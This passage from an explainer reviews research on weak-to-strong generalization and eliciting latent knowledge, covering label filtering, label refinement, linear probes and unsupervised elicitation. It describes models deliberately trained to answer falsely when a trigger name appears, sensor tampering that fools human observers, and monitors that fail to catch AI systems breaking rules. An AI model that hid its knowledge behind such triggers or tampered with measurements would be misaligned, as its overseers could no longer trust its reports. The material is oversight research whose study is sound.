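Christiano and colleagues would avoid labelling errors by using only questions that people can answer reliably. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how well people do on them. They trained models on correct solutions to puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300, and tested them on puzzles rated above 2,000. The models did about as well on these hard puzzles as before training, or slightly worse. But they improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the ones they trained on, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more.

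On the language tasks, the experimenters varied the difficulty of the training questions while keeping their number the same and all labels correct. Including harder questions generally raised accuracy, though large models trained on easy ones often did well. Leaving out hard questions can therefore lower accuracy even when there are no mistakes to copy. But these failures do not show that a model has learned to simulate anyone, because a model that has not learned to solve hard questions would fail in the same way.

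### Why a student can correct its supervisor

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) summarises a 2024 theory by Hunter Lang and colleagues, in which a student can improve on its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes.

Oh and colleagues prove that a student can outperform its supervisor even when it is able to fit the supervisor's errors. In their model, some items contain an easy clue to the true label, some a hard clue, and some both. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only easy clues, so it is right half the time on items with only a hard clue. The student is a more flexible network that can use either kind. The supervisor correctly labels items with both clues by using the easy one, and the student can learn from these items what the hard one means. The student can then correctly label items that have only a hard clue.

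With enough data, the student reaches almost zero error while still disagreeing with a substantial share of its training labels. If training continues until the student matches every label, its error rises again to nearly the supervisor's. Oh and colleagues observed this rise in simulations but did not prove it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which uses a different analysis, traces the main limits to the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and also warns against training the student too long.

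In the vault, the easy clue might be a photograph taped over the lens and the hard clue a corrupted region of memory. A reporter could learn what corrupted memory means from cases where a thief leaves both clues. But when only the memory is corrupted, people answer "Yes" every time rather than guessing, so those labels contradict what the reporter learned from the other cases.

A student's benefit from training also depends on which errors it is able to absorb. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that can represent only certain patterns and that minimise squared error. They split a supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, with average square r, and a part it cannot, with average square u. The student inherits the first and filters out the second. If its error would be A even with correct labels, then

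supervisor's error = r + u and student's error = A + r.

Training therefore improves on the supervisor exactly when u is greater than A. Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors' error is 5 in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The formula gives these figures if A is 2 and the supervisors' error has parts of size 1 and 4. The student's error is 3 if it filters out the larger part and 6 if it filters out the smaller part. The same student can therefore end up with very different error rates after learning from supervisors with the same error rate.

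Nor can developers always find out from the labels whether training has helped. In another example from the same work, a, b and c are independent coin tosses worth +1 or −1, and the student can use a and b but not c. A supervisor says 2a + b + c, from which the student learns 2a + b. The truth is either a/2 + c or its exact opposite:

| Truth | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
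|---|---|---|
| a/2 + c | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −(a/2 + c) | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Two worlds can have the same inputs, supervisor's labels and student's answers, even though the student is worse than its supervisor in one and better in the other. Li and Cai prove that without correct labels, any method of judging whether training helped will be wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds. A modest number of correct labels can show whether training helped, and the number needed to choose between supervisors does not grow with the complexity of the student's representation. These results cover linear learners, such as a simple classifier on a frozen network, and do not extend to fully fine-tuned language models.

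### An error that more weak labels do not remove

A strong model may already contain the right way of answering and several wrong ones. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, represent the way of answering as a hidden variable K, the *latent concept*. In the vault example, one concept might be to report what is in the room, and another to report what an observer would say.

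Let p stand for probabilities in the pretrained model and q for those in the version that developers want. Somerstep and colleagues assume that

p(y | x, k) = q(y | x, k), but p(k | x) ≠ q(k | x).

The pretrained model would give the desired answer to a question x if it used the right concept, but it mixes concepts in the wrong proportions. Developers can see the pretrained model's answers and a weak supervisor's labels, but not the desired answers. The supervisor's labels have their own bias, which the pretrained model can't be expected to have learned.

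In this setting, weak training fits one function to both sets of answers. Both sets are biased in general, so a compromise between them is biased too, and more data only brings the student closer to the wrong function.

A method called label refinement tries to do better by using what the strong model knows. Developers put some of the supervisor's labelled examples in the strong model's prompt and let it answer the questions again. The examples help it to infer which concept they want, and the new answers become training labels. Among these refined labels, the share that comes from concept k is

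q̂(k | x) = Σ q(k′ | x) · P(k | x, k′), summed over the possible concepts k′,

where P(k | x, k′) is the chance that the model infers concept k when the examples came from k′. Suppose developers always want the contents of the room, and the examples convey this nine times in ten. One refined label in ten still reports what an observer would say. A million refined labels will contain the same proportion. Examples from observers who were fooled would increase it, because such examples fit the wrong concept better than the right one.

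Somerstep and colleagues prove that a different procedure does converge to the desired answers. It uses deconvolution, which recovers the components of a mixture from the mixture itself. They call the procedure idealised and say it may not be practical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning. It also depends on strong assumptions, including a known mathematical form for the answers that each concept produces. The procedure would have nothing to recover if the pretrained model had no concept that corresponded to the truth.

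### Selecting the labels a student can trust

If a student copies predictable errors, developers could try to remove those errors before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from a supervisor's internal state whether the supervisor's answer was correct. They trained the network on questions with known answers, applied it to different questions in the same format, and gave the student only the labels that the network rated most likely to be correct.

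The results were close to those of training on correct labels. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each student answered correctly:

| Supervisor and its accuracy | Student | Before training | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, 43.1% | OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 52.6% | Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
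| Qwen3-1.7B, 4.3% | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |

In the general-knowledge tests, about 98% of the labels that passed the filter were correct, so the students learned from nearly clean data. The filter was much less effective when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report how much of the improvement from correct labels each method recovers, measured from the student's performance before training. The PGR that Burns and colleagues used starts from the supervisor's accuracy instead. By that measure, the Qwen3-14B student scores 78% before any training, because it could already answer most of the questions. In mathematics, unfiltered labels from a very poor supervisor produced most of the possible gain, which suggests that much of the benefit came from practice on the task rather than from accurate labels.

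The filter relies on the supervisor being in a different state when it is wrong. This is plausible for a small model that is guessing. But a person watching hacked footage of a diamond may be in the same state of mind as one watching real footage, and then examining the person would not show which answer to trust.

### Reading the truth behind a wrong answer

Other experiments look for the right answers in a model's internal state rather than trying to correct its wrong ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, and he says a city is a regional capital if it is the most populous city in the region. The researchers trained eight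 models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models.

They then trained *probes*, linear classifiers that take a network's internal state as input. A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to detect either the truth or what the model was about to say, because the two coincide there, though they differ on Bob's questions. This is a small version of the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator.

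Probes on the middle layers of the networks mostly followed the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the difference between Bob's untruthful answers and Alice's truthful ones. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true item above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on the truth in Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, which closes about 75% of the gap between those two scores.

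The result depends on which layer is probed. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best probe on the kind of question used in training. This method requires no labels from Bob's questions. The averages also hide differences between tasks. On a set of science questions, the best method in the harder test recovered less than half of the gap.

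This is evidence that ordinary training can produce a probe that tracks the truth when both readings fit the labels. The models made this fairly easy, though, because they were trained on correct labels for all of Alice's questions, so Mallen and colleagues knew that the truth was available, and a single name in the prompt determined when the answers would be false. The probes' training labels also contained no errors.

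*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) resembles the vault example more closely. Mallen and colleagues describe it as training models on measurements that stand in for an outcome, then testing whether various methods can predict the outcome itself after training only on examples where the measurements were accurate. Unlike the quirky models, these models were not trained directly on the truth. Simple techniques beat the baselines but left considerable room for improvement. The paper also concludes that researchers still need datasets that capture more of the structure of real tampering.

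### Learning without labels

One way to keep a model from copying its supervisor is to train it without a supervisor's labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method called internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that a pretrained model can predict from one another. In the version for large datasets, the model first labels all the data, and a separate step corrects contradictions. The method then divides the labeled data into several parts, trains the model on all but one, and uses it to relabel the part left out. It repeats this for every part, over several rounds.

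*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that coherence optimization and similar methods have matched fine-tuning on correct labels, although they use only unlabelled questions and a pretrained model. The paper's explanation starts from what makes a set of labels coherent: the pretrained model assigns the set as a whole a high probability, or equivalently, the set has a short description in terms of what the model has learned. The method therefore favours labels that pretraining has made simple to describe, which may include popular opinions as well as true answers. The paper also notes that the process as a whole is only partly unsupervised, because pretraining has its own data.

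In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note that internal coherence maximization matched correct labels on small training sets. They tested such methods in cases where something other than the truth stands out more to the model. Their models had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem, and the researchers altered one solution at random so that it stood out. When the prompt said that a character agreed with the altered solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

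The experiments also used political statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was true, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

Some of these methods search for a direction in the model's internal state along which a statement and its negation receive opposite answers. Truth has this property, but so do a person's beliefs, at least when they are consistent. Christiano and colleagues found the same weakness in tests of consistency. Mallen and colleagues encountered a related problem. Their unsupervised probes recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test when trained on Alice's easy questions. When trained on all the questions, as the probes' designers intended, one kind recovered 36% and the other 15%.

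Canavan and colleagues also found that most methods were poor at recognising malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe ones. The best method, a probe trained on a separate and much easier task with correct labels, did well only with the larger of two models. On a mixture of mathematics and political value judgments, the methods were about as confident about the value judgments, which have no agreed answer, as about the mathematics. Combining several unsupervised probes, or adding labels for easy questions, helped only partly.

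### How far the results transfer

The students in these experiments had often learned the answers in pretraining, before they saw any labels. On many of the tasks, giving the largest models that Burns and colleagues tested five examples in a prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them. The pretraining data included questions on these subjects and good answers written by people. In contrast, a model that has discovered how a new kind of attack on a camera works may never have been trained on a description of it. The experiment with photographs partly addresses this difference, because its students had seen no labeled pictures before the experiment. They still recovered 41.5% and 57.8% of the gap, but the labels were for everyday objects.

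The supervisors' errors were also unlike human ones. Language models learn from far more text by people than by small, inaccurate classifiers, so they may predict a person's mistakes more easily than a weak model's. The tests with easily imitated errors suggest that this would lower PGR considerably. Burns and colleagues proposed checking this by having third-grade children supervise a strong model.

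Not every difference makes the results too optimistic. Larger students repeated fewer errors, and the probes that Mallen and colleagues trained transferred better in more capable models. Fine-tuning on a weak model's labels also made the truth easier to find inside the student, even though some of those labels were wrong. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that a probe trained on correct labels was 72% accurate on the original network and 78% accurate on the network fine-tuned on the flawed labels.

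Average accuracy matters less when an AI searches for plans that its judge will approve. Burns and colleagues measured how well student models predicted preferences, but did not train another model using those predictions as the reward. A student with a high PGR might still make a few mistakes that such training would find, and Burns and colleagues list this as a question for later work.

The experimenters also relied on answer keys. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Uzunoğlu and colleagues needed correct answers to train their filter. Unsupervised probes find a direction but not which end of it means "true", so Mallen and colleagues and Canavan and colleagues both used labels to decide. A small answer key is easy to obtain when people can answer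 the questions. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice. That developer has no answer key for those cases, and may not learn that the method is inadequate until it fails catastrophically.
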